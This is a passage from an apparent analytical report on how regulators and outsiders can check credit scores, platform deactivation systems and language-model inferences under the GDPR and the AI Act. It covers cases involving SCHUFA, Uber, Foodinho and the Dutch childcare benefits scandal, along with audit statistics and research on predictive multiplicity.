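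The new score will not replace all of SCHUFA's other scores. In September 2026, NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA had been offering lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that lenders request it about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria. *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, and that more special models are to follow. The magazine had praised the new score but now accuses SCHUFA of damaging the trust it had begun to earn. It does not object to special scores in principle, because it thinks a bank would be foolish to assess a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 loan.

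SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score and that the new one replaces just the six industry scores. The record partly supports this, because SCHUFA excluded models made for individual customers when it presented the project under the slogan "One score for all". But that exclusion doesn't cover a mortgage score offered to lenders generally. The need for a special model also doesn't justify keeping its points secret, since SCHUFA could publish them in a second table.

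## What data protection authorities have checked, and with what staff

SCHUFA does not disclose the points behind its mortgage score to the public, but it could not withhold them from the data protection authority of Hesse, the German state where it has its headquarters. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority order a controller to provide any information the authority needs, audit the controller, obtain all the personal data necessary for its tasks, and enter the premises to examine the equipment.

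The article does not mention source code or test runs, but it covers both, because a program is information and the computer that runs it is equipment. In the invented lender example, an inspector could enter 3 years at an address and a 4-year-old account into the lender's own software, get 595 points instead of the published 610, and find the fault in an afternoon. She could then demand all the borrowers' scores and repayments to check whether the points make sense. In theory, an authority can carry out every check that a person cannot, but the best-known investigations have mostly dealt with other questions.

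### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is more explicit about testing, but it gives the strongest powers to other bodies. Market surveillance authorities check whether products comply with the Act. Under Article 74, they can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can demand the source code only if other tests and checks have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess compliance. For a bank's credit scoring system, the market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor.

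Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities, access to the documentation the Act requires. If the documents do not show whether a system has infringed someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. These powers will probably be of little use for now, because most of the duties to keep this documentation are also postponed to December 2027 and do not apply to older systems.

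### Uber's drivers ask for their data

The longest of the major cases began with French Uber drivers who wanted to know why the app had cut off their income. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped them seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 21 drivers, and about 150 more joined later. The French authority passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

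The Dutch authority first considered whether drivers could obtain their data and read it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) shows that the authority's investigators examined the menus of the drivers' app, the files Uber sent in reply to access requests, the notes explaining those files, and the privacy statement. To find the request form, a driver had to tap "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", and go through several more steps.

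The files were tables stored as text, with commas between the values. Dutch and French computers often treat a comma as a decimal mark, so a driver who opened a file might see unsorted text. Uber correctly argued that this format is better for analysis than a PDF. The authority accepted the format but objected that Uber had not explained how to display the table. The notes were also only in English. Uber replied that French drivers must take an English test to get their licence, but the authority pointed out that candidates can make up for a poor English result in other parts of the exam.

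The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. The decision made it easier for drivers to check the input data, but it did not address whether Uber's data about them was correct.

### Did a person decide?

Other drivers had meanwhile sued Uber in Amsterdam, claiming that software had dismissed them. Uber said its employees had reviewed their cases. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account but found that Ola, a rival, had made automated decisions, according to All Global News' *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry*.

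The appeal court took the opposite view in April 2023. *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that the judges considered the human reviews "only a symbolic act". They also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying, plus €4,000 for each additional day.

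Two courts thus disagreed about whether people had really decided these cases, partly because the legal standard concerns the quality of the review. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines do not accept "a token review" as human involvement. An employee's name on the file is therefore weak evidence of a real review. Logs would be much better evidence if they showed when the software flagged a driver, how long an employee had the case open, which data she could see and how often she overruled the software. If staff had confirmed all of 1,000 flags after ten seconds each, it would be hard to believe that they had considered the drivers' side.

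### The fine of €824,990,000

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber for the automated decisions in the French complaint. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party as the body where national authorities coordinate their work, summarises the ruling in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated their accounts if the ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

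The authority found that Uber had taken fully automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits, and had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions and deactivations.

Uber disputes an important part of this. According to Sterling, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate, but not to whether a person decided those cases.

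Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, because the public summaries do not describe the evidence. The CNIL announcement says that French staff helped carry out the checks and analyse the evidence, but not whether the evidence was logs, internal instructions, interviews or code. Some weeks after the announcement, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), noted that the Dutch authority had not published the full decision.

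The summaries also do not show that the software flagged the wrong drivers, and nobody outside Uber knows how many of the flags were mistakes. For example, the software flagged drivers who seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. One of them may have taken the longer route because the shorter one was closed, and an employee who looked at the trip might have noticed. Uber was fined for the lack of human review, which would have breached Article 22 even if every flag had been correct.

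The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. It is still contesting the €10 million fine and a €290 million fine imposed in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. More than six years after the first complaint, none of the three resulting fines is final. Drivers receive nothing from the fines, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

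The rules for such cases have since become stricter. Kaamel explains that under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons. The platform can no longer argue that an automated deactivation was necessary for its contract with the worker. Authorities will still have to find out whether the human did more than click "confirm".

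### Inspectors at Foodinho

In Italy, inspectors visited the offices of Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, and watched staff use its system. Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho rider, had a fatal accident in Florence while making a delivery on 1 October 2022. After newspapers reported that his account had been deactivated, the Italian data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. It sent a special unit of the financial police to the company in December 2022 and February 2023. A third visit followed in July 2023, after someone reported concerns about the riders' app.

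*Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) describes an inspection in which a Foodinho manager logged in to the platform and showed inspectors a constantly updated map of riders' positions. Clicking on a rider brought up a code number, and clicking on that number opened the rider's documents and past deliveries. The account of Galassi, a rider who had died, was marked as disabled for "other" reasons because the menu had no entry for death.

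An analyst at the company also retrieved the totals for 2022, which no rider could have discovered from an access request. Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 riders' accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 riders had made a delivery since the start of that year, so the company presumably blocked many of them more than once.

Going back to Foodinho several times was also useful. In December 2022 the company said that an employee had disabled Galassi's account by hand to stop other people from using it, and that the system had then automatically sent him a deactivation message by mistake. In March 2023 it attributed the message to human error. Both statements may be true, since an employee's click could have triggered the automatic message, but an inspector can ask about the difference.

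The inspectors also noticed that the platform listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking a rider. Foodinho replied that they were part of a standard tool for the whole group and that it did not use them in Italy. It then asked the Spanish company that runs the platform to switch them off. Checking whether anyone had used them before would require searching all past blocks by reason, because the menu shows only which reasons were available.

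### A score that depends on other riders

The inspectors obtained a fairly complete description of Foodinho's "excellence score", which rates riders on their last 28 days of work. The score has four components, and their weights differ between cities. In Florence, the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work at the busiest times for 17%, and missing a booked slot for 5%. Recent days counted more than earlier ones.

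The platform rescales each component so that the lowest value among the city's riders becomes 0 and the highest becomes 5. If the scaling is linear, the calculation is

rescaled value = 5 × (rider's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose customer ratings in Florence range from 4 to 5 and a rider has 4.2. Her rescaled rating is 5 × 0.2 / 1 = 1.0. If the riders with the worst ratings leave and the lowest rating rises to 4.1, her rescaled rating falls to 5 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.56. With a weight of 33%, her overall score drops by about 0.15 points, although her customers are as satisfied as before.

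A rider who knew all four weights and all her own data could not recalculate her score, because she would also need the lowest and highest values in the city, which come from other riders' data. A person can recalculate SCHUFA's new score using only the published tables and their own file. For a score like Foodinho's, an authority can check more than a rider can, because it can demand the whole fleet's data and recalculate as many scores as it likes.

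The authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists the provisions the authority applied, including those on informing people, human intervention in automated decisions, assessing risks in advance and the accuracy of personal data. Applying the accuracy provision does not necessarily mean the authority found the score wrong, because a mistaken deactivation message is inaccurate too. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), the company also had to take measures against improper and discriminatory uses of customer feedback.

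### Ordering companies to check themselves

This was Foodinho's second fine, after one of €2.6 million in June 2021. Wikilabour (2021), an Italian labour law site, reports that in the earlier case the company had not properly informed riders how the system worked and had no safeguards to ensure that the algorithms' results were accurate and correct. The same summer, the Italian authority fined Foodinho's competitor Deliveroo €2.5 million and, according to JD Supra, ordered it to introduce measures to check regularly that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate.

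These decisions are unusual because they directly address whether inferences are sound. The authority could act because the company could not show that it had tested its results. It did not have to prove that any rider's score was wrong. Similarly, Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences would require a controller to justify its method in advance. Such an order also costs the authority little, since the company has the data and pays for the tests.

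Its weakness is that the company then checks its own work. Deliveroo could define "accurate" leniently, for example as the program not crashing, and report no problems. Somebody at the authority has to read the test reports critically and occasionally repeat a test.

### Refused loans and credit cards

On 7 October 2026 the Italian authority adopted two decisions about a woman who had been refused a loan. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) explains that she worked for the Italian post office, Poste Italiane, and had applied through it for a loan from Deutsche Bank. When the bank refused her, it entered her income and existing debts in a platform it shared with the post office. She complained that colleagues who handled loans could read the entry.

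The authority fined Poste Italiane €48,000 and the bank €33,000 because their privacy notices did not tell applicants that each company received data from the other. The two companies also mentioned "pre-scoring" codes and a score based on how applicants used their post office accounts. The authority recorded these statements but made no finding about the score, or about whether the refusal was automated or justified.

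This is understandable, as the woman had complained about who saw her data and had asked for its erasure. Both companies erased it during the investigation. The erasure protects her privacy, but nobody can now check whether the bank had the right figures. A person who may want to contest a refusal should get a copy of her data before she asks for erasure.

In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company for not adequately explaining automated decisions to customers who asked for reasons. The company's software had refused several customers' credit card applications although their creditworthiness was good. The authority did not announce that the software had miscalculated anything. A lender can refuse a creditworthy applicant on other grounds, such as too little income for the limit she wants.

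German authorities also act on how companies use scores, even when the scores may be correct. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

The Dutch data protection authority investigated a case of far more serious harm. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. In a report published in July 2020, the authority examined one part of the affair, the use of nationality.

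The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although it did not need this information to decide on benefits. The tax administration also used applicants' Dutch citizenship status in a risk model that selected applications for closer inspection, and its officials used nationality in their search for organised fraud. The authority held that this processing was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

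An individual parent could hardly have found this out. Her file might have shown her nationality, but not that the model used it. The authority had to establish which characteristics the model used, which is part of a procedure check, and then judge whether the tax administration was allowed to use them.

The authority did not need to work out how often the model was wrong, because a model that uses an unlawful characteristic is unlawful even if it predicts errors in applications fairly well. The mistakes were what mattered to the parents. But the harm also depended on how officials treated the people the model selected, since an official who investigates a correct application because of a bad risk score can still find nothing wrong with it.

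In each of these cases, it was easier to prove a breach of the rules than an error in the result. An authority can show a court a letter that gives no reasons, or a list of model inputs with a forbidden entry. To prove that a credit score is unsound, it would need thousands of repayment records, a statistician and an answer to the company's own statistician. It could collect the same fine with much less work by proving that an explanation was missing. So a company with lawful data and well-written letters has little reason to fear that an authority will test its model.

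### What authorities consider a meaningful explanation

Custers and Heijne surveyed data protection authorities about access requests that involve automated decisions or profiling. They asked the authorities what impression they had of how organisations answer these requests, and what they considered essential. They sent the survey to the authorities in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area, and 21 returned it.

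| Information | Controllers provide it | It is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 100% | 88% |
| Data obtained from others | 64% | 81% |
| Inferred data | 67% | 81% |
| Categories or profiles assigned to the person | 58% | 88% |
| How the algorithm works, or its rationale | 30% | 69% |
| The algorithm's code | 0% | 6% |

These percentages look more precise than they are. Only 10 to 12 authorities answered each question about practice, so 30% means three authorities. Sixteen answered the question about what is essential.

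Even so, the right-hand column shows that about five of the 16 authorities did not consider a description of how the algorithm works essential, although the GDPR expressly requires meaningful information about the logic involved. Only one wanted people to receive the code. The CJEU later took the same view as the other authorities on this point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, although the Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to have the formula.

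Authorities had also received very few complaints on the subject. About half kept no separate figures on complaints about access, and among the others only Malta and Spain could each identify one about automated decisions. The Maltese complaint dated from before the GDPR. In the Spanish case, a bank refused a man a credit card and then gave an incomplete answer when he asked for his data. The Spanish authority found that the bank had not told him that an automated system made the decision or explained the decision's logic, and ordered a full reply.

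A low number of complaints does not prove that explanations were good. The Spanish customer did not know that software had refused him, and most people in his position would not think of complaining about an algorithm. In a Dutch survey from April 2026, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. An authority that waits for complaints will therefore miss many faulty systems.

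When Custers and Heijne did their survey, no authority had specific guidance on explaining automated decisions. The Dutch authority has since produced some. In March 2025 it consulted the public on what counts as meaningful human intervention. It proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary. In April 2026 it followed with a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation, including how far trade secrets can limit that right.

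### Too many complaints and too few engineers

Testing a model takes people who can read code and analyse data, and authorities have long been short of them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities from all 27 member states for *GDPR in practice* (June 2024). Many said they lacked money and staff, especially technical specialists, whom private companies can pay better. They also said handling individual complaints left them little time for investigations of their own.

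This problem affects the kinds of systems described here more than others. An authority has to answer a complaint that a shop won't delete an email address. But nobody may ever complain about a scoring model that gives 5 points instead of 10, so the authority can check it only in whatever time is left. The authority in the Foodinho case opened the investigation itself, but only after newspapers had reported a rider's death.

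There are few good figures on technical staff. The browser company Brave counted technical specialists at 28 national authorities in 2020 and found that only five had more than ten. Brave had an interest in the subject, as it had complained to several authorities about online advertising. The count is also old, and some authorities have since set up specialised teams. The French authority announced a department for artificial intelligence in January 2023, initially with five people. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch authority has coordinated national supervision of AI and algorithms since 2023 and publishes a report on their risks twice a year.

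Five lawyers and engineers can write guidance for a whole country, but they cannot test many of its credit models. Complaints are also increasing. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching the authorities' capacity, PPC Land reports. The Board asked the European Commission for a law that would let regulators in different fields exchange information. Such a law could help with credit scoring, because financial supervisors already receive the validation results that a data protection authority would otherwise have to produce itself.

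Fines remain rare. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases. At that rate, a company is unlikely to be fined for a fault that only a technical inspection would reveal. A low rate is not in itself a failure, since many complaints are minor and an authority can settle them with a letter.

### Checklists and software for audits

Authorities have begun developing tools that could make such inspections quicker. The European Data Protection Board commissioned a checklist for auditing AI systems from an outside expert, Gemma Galdon Clavell, and published it in June 2024. An auditor using the checklist starts with the model's documentation, maps how the organisation uses the model, looks for points where bias can enter, and compares the system's results for different groups of people.

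The last step goes further than the inspections described above, because it requires output from the real system. For a credit model, an auditor would compare how often it classed reliable men and reliable women as bad risks. She would need to know who later repaid and the sex of each applicant, which the lender may have chosen not to collect. The checklist is an expert's proposal and does not oblige any authority to carry out such audits.

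The French authority is developing software to help answer the narrower question of whether an AI model contains personal data. A model trained on personal records can sometimes reproduce parts of those records, or respond differently to records used in its training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based partly on how well it resists attempts to extract personal data. Research papers describe many such attacks, but companies and authorities had no common way of running them.

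In June 2025 the French authority therefore started a project called PANAME with the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital expertise and researchers led by the institute Inria. They planned to spend 18 months, until around the end of 2026, building a software library that runs these tests in a standard way, and to make all or part of it open source.

The library would mainly help with lawfulness checks. If it extracts a patient's name and diagnosis from a hospital's model, the hospital cannot claim that the model is anonymous and outside the GDPR. It would not help the patient find out whether the model estimated her risk of heart disease correctly, because a model that retains none of the names it was trained on can still give her the wrong result.

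## Why complex models are hard to check from outside

An authority can order a company to hand over its software, but a person normally has only her own data and result. Campaign groups and researchers have at best a collection of such pairs of data and results. How much they can learn about a hidden model from these pairs is partly a mathematical question.

### One score fits many formulas

If the invented lender kept its formula secret, an outsider would be missing four numbers: the base of 500 and the three weights. With a for address years, c for account years and d for open defaults, the formula is

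score = b₀ + b₁a + b₂c + b₃d

Each applicant supplies one equation. The woman whom the faulty software scored had 3 years at her address, a 4-year-old account, no default and a score of 595, so she knows that b₀ + 3b₁ + 4b₂ = 595. Infinitely many combinations of b₀, b₁ and b₂ satisfy this equation, and she learns nothing about b₃. The two applicants who compared scores with her add two equations, which are enough to determine b₀, b₁ and b₂. A fourth applicant with the same history plus one default scores 445, so the default must have lowered the score by 150 points, which gives b₃.

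The four cases have to be independent, meaning that no equation follows from the others. If the woman waits a year, she gets a second equation, but her address and her account are both a year older. Her score is 25 points higher, so she learns that b₁ + b₂ = 25 but cannot tell whether b₁ and b₂ are 5 and 20 or 10 and 15. Each further year gives her the same information until she moves house.

The Vienna court's expert asked for the cases of 25 other people in order to test a disclosed formula, which is easier than discovering a secret one. A single case that doesn't fit shows that the formula is wrong. But a company could make up its formula after seeing the cases, and with 25 adjustable numbers it can usually make a false formula fit all 25. A match on every case is therefore strong evidence for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but very weak evidence for one with thirty.

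The number of unknowns grows with the number of features, and much faster if features interact. An interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on another, for example if a default costs 150 points but only 50 for someone with an account over ten years old. For features that can only be "yes" or "no", an outsider needs at least this many independent cases:

| Features | The formula only adds points | Pairs of features can interact | Any combination can matter |
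|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 | 13 | 79 | 4,096 |
| 43 | 44 | 947 | about 9 trillion |
| 250 | 251 | 31,376 | more than 10⁷⁵ |

SCHUFA's old score used about 250 pieces of data. If each was one feature and journalists knew every input, the 2,000 or so reports they analysed for OpenSCHUFA might have been enough to work out a formula that only added points. The reports would have been far too few if pairs of features interacted.

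The last column is a worst case. Real models ignore most combinations, and an investigator who accepts an approximation needs far fewer cases. But the table assumes that everyone knows their exact score. An applicant who is told only that the lender refused her knows that her score was below 600, which narrows down the formula much less than an exact score would. An authority that can run the software avoids most of these difficulties because it can choose its cases, such as two invented applicants who differ only in one default.

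### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose the lender has published its formula and an auditor wants to know whether it really uses that formula for everyone. If it departs from the formula in a share e of cases, and she recalculates n randomly chosen cases, her chance of finding at least one departure is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Here 1 − e is the chance that one case is correct, and (1 − e)ⁿ is the chance that all n are. If the lender gets 1% of cases wrong, she needs to check 299 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it gets 0.1% wrong, she needs to check 2,995.

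An authority can demand 299 files in one letter. A person has only her own file, so she has a 1% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of files. The 25 cases in Vienna would have had only a 22% chance of revealing such a fault, but a 93% chance of revealing one that affects 10% of files. noyb collected the CRIF scores of 2,440 people, which would have been more than enough, but they were volunteers and noyb didn't have the formula.

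The auditor has to pick the cases herself, from decisions the lender has already made. Otherwise the lender can leave out the bad ones, or run the correct program only on the day of the test. If she checks 299 cases and finds no errors, she can be fairly confident that the lender gets fewer than 1% wrong, but with a million customers that could still be 9,000 people. If she suspects that a fault affects a particular group, she should sample within it. For example, if half of all applicants with a foreign address get a wrong score, sampling five of their files gives her a 97% chance of finding at least one.

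### Predictions that nobody can check yet

A recalculated score is either correct or incorrect when it is produced, but nobody can compare the prediction behind it with the facts until the person has repaid or defaulted. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) call this the verifiability problem in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*.

The difficulty of checking complex models from outside weakens Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that people cannot use this right to correct inferences. Häuselmann and Custers argue that the right should cover all personal data, including predictions, but that people could rarely use it to correct predictions. They conclude from the case law that a person needs objectively verifiable evidence that the proposed correction is accurate. A birth certificate is enough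 to correct a date of birth, but no document proves that somebody will repay a loan, so the controller can refuse a request to correct that prediction.

Inferred emotions are hard to check for a different reason. If software concludes from a woman's face that she is angry, she knows better than anyone whether that is true, but her only evidence is her own word.

The evidence requirement may be less strict than this suggests. In *Deldits*, a dispute about a refugee's gender in an official register, the CJEU held in March 2025 that a person need only provide the evidence that can reasonably be required. That helps when there is a fact to prove, but much less when the data is a prediction. Silva Gomes (2025), in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, sees more scope in the second half of Article 16, the right to have incomplete data completed. In her example, a file correctly records that someone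 faced proceedings over a debt but omits the finding that a third party owed the money. The entry is true but misleading, and the person can have the finding added.

Her example suggests the best reply to the verifiability problem, which is that people can still contest the inputs to a prediction. The Advocate General in *SCHUFA Holding* also understood rectification as applying to the data behind a score. Häuselmann and Custers object that a prediction from correct data is still unverifiable. But someone with enough records can also contest whether such predictions are statistically valid.

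Prisons in Catalonia, for example, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to establish who had returned to prison for a new offence within five years, covering about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019. RisCanvi had missed 84% of the people released in 2019 who returned to prison for a new offence in that time. No inmate could have discovered this from his own file, and nobody could have known the full result before the five-year period ended in 2024.

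Matsumi and Solove, cited by Häuselmann and Custers, doubt that accuracy is the right test for predictions. They argue that an unverifiable prediction is not inaccurate and that the law should judge it by whether it is fair and whether it causes unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law depends on the purpose of the data, and that nobody has settled how accurate a prediction must be for a given purpose.

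Their own proposal is to reverse the burden of proof. If a person contests an automated inference, the controller would have to correct it or stop using it, unless it can show that its interests prevail. The person would no longer have to prove that the inference is wrong, which is impossible for her to do. But a bank might win by showing how much it needs credit scores, without showing that her score is sound.

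### Proxies that nobody chose

An authority can check a list of a model's inputs for forbidden characteristics, as the Dutch authority did with nationality. This works less well for models that learn from data, because they can pick up a sensitive characteristic through inputs that correlate with it, called proxies.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), three language models repeatedly chose 10 posts to recommend from pools of 100. The posts came from 1,000 users of X who had reported their age, sex, politics and other characteristics in a survey. Even when the models were given only the text, they favoured older authors. People aged 65 and over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the posts passed over, by 3.5 percentage points. One reason is that the models tended to choose posts about news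 and social issues, which made up 49% of the posts by this age group but only 15% of those by people under 25. Telling the models who the authors were changed the results little.

An inspector reading the list of inputs would have found no ages. To notice the effect, she would have needed the authors' ages, which a company may not hold. Tracing the effect is even harder, because the typical link between an author's characteristics and the recommendations shrank by only a third when the researchers accounted for topic, length, tone and similar features.

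### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two lenders each use a model that is wrong about 10 of every 100 applicants. If the models are wrong about different people, they disagree about 20 applicants. Each of those 20 gets a loan from one lender but not the other. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity. They call the set of models that are about as accurate as the best one a Rashomon set, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

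In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun found that a competing model with accuracy within one percentage point of the best model's could change the prediction for 17% of people. In data on violent reoffending in the United States, models in this range gave conflicting predictions for 73% of African Americans and 37% of white people.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examined more than two million small decision trees, which classify people by a short series of yes-or-no questions. On data about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, 52% of people received conflicting predictions. This figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone for whom even one tree gave a different prediction from the rest. They therefore also calculated each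 person's conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. If 60 of 100 models accept an applicant and 40 refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.4. If 99 accept her and one refuses her, it is 0.01.

Models disagreed less in the Catalan data. Singh and Castillo built 78 models of similar accuracy, and two chosen at random agreed about 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of inmates, and most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. The models may have agreed more partly because the researchers restricted them more tightly than earlier studies did, for instance by ruling out any model in which progress in rehabilitation raised an inmate's risk. How arbitrary a prediction is thus depends on the data and on the restrictions the builders place on their models.

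These 78 models gave similar answers with very different weights. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also examines the possibility that models reach the same decision from different features, but warns that different explanations do not prove that the models work differently inside. That possibility makes the problem of the hidden formula worse for outsiders. Even if a campaign group finds a formula that reproduces every score it has collected, the company may be using another one, and the reasons the group gives people for their scores may be wrong.

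Recalculating a score reveals none of this, because it tests only the model the company chose. The refused applicant can fairly ask why the company chose that model. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), legal and technical scholars have called this a "crisis of justifiability".

An authority could estimate how many people receive conflicting predictions without finding every possible model. With 500 models trained on varied samples of the data and with varied settings, Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 48% of the people in the COMPAS data, close to the 52% found with two million trees. They argue that the AI Act supports such tests because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". But the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could answer that figures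 for groups are enough. Under their proposal, the bank would see the conflict ratio and have an employee look at the doubtful cases, but the applicant would not necessarily see the ratio.

The same company can also produce several of these models in succession. Training often involves random choices, such as the starting values or the records used, and many companies retrain regularly on newer data. Someone near the threshold may get a refusal in March and a loan in April although nothing in her file has changed. An auditor has to check each of her 299 cases against the version of the model used to decide it, or an ordinary update will look like a departure from the rules. If the company has not kept the old version, nobody can repeat the March calculation.

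### Traits that language models infer on request

A credit agency's score is at least stored in a file, but a language model can produce an inference that is not stored anywhere, in answer to a question nobody has asked before. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She does not mention her position or her relationship with the manager, but the model can infer something about both, and about her health. The paper distinguishes such inferences from memory, which is the facts a chatbot saves from earlier conversations.

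An access request can retrieve a person's conversations with a language model and the facts saved about them, but not an inference that the model has yet to make or one that an advertiser's software used once and discarded. The model may also give a different answer to the same question next time, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

With enough text, these inferences can be very accurate. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the comments of 208 Reddit users, about 450 per person on average, after removing direct statements of age and sex. Asking the model for both gave the right answer about 92% of the time, although an age range counted as right if it contained the true age. The researchers' own method was right 85% of the time but linked each answer to particular comments, typically about 3% of the user's total. These links could help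 a person see which comments reveal her age or sex, but they don't fully explain the inference, because the cited comments alone were enough for a correct answer in only 52% of cases.

Deleting personal details from chats gives limited protection too. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested an openly available model on chat histories with no explicit self-disclosures. The model scored 0.86 for inferring users' country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The errors disproportionately affected people who did not fit a stereotype, such as women in technical jobs and older users of technology.

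Other results are much weaker. When Pagan and colleagues asked Claude to guess authors' characteristics from single posts, it was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "female". For most other characteristics, it did no better than always giving the same answer. It was right about race 79% of the time, but always guessing "white" would have done as well, because 79% of the authors were white. It recognised only 17% of the Black authors.

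The amount of text explains only part of the difference. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the model Kimi had whole conversations, but it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Accuracy also depends on the trait being inferred. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek identified users' broad occupational group 68% to 78% of the time, but the narrower group only 56% to 62% of the time. Some of these tests used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

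Models also make unsupported claims about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person had no support in the three facts or rested on a stereotype. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, and some tasks, such as describing the flat, required the models to invent details. Such guesses are more worrying when a chatbot saves them. In a pilot with only two invented people, most of the models kept adding inferred traits to their notes, and the five that added the most removed hardly any. However, the researchers had instructed the models to preserve earlier entries.

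Asking models to check themselves may not help a company choose a reliable one. Sun and colleagues found that the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most such claims, although 12 models are too few to be sure.

People have also complained to authorities about false statements. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about him. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and number of children.

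Unlike a credit prediction, both statements could be checked against the facts, and the men concerned could see the error at once. But a language model has no entry for a date of birth to overwrite. It generates the date from a vast number of numerical weights, which it also uses for everything else it writes.

### The case for simpler models

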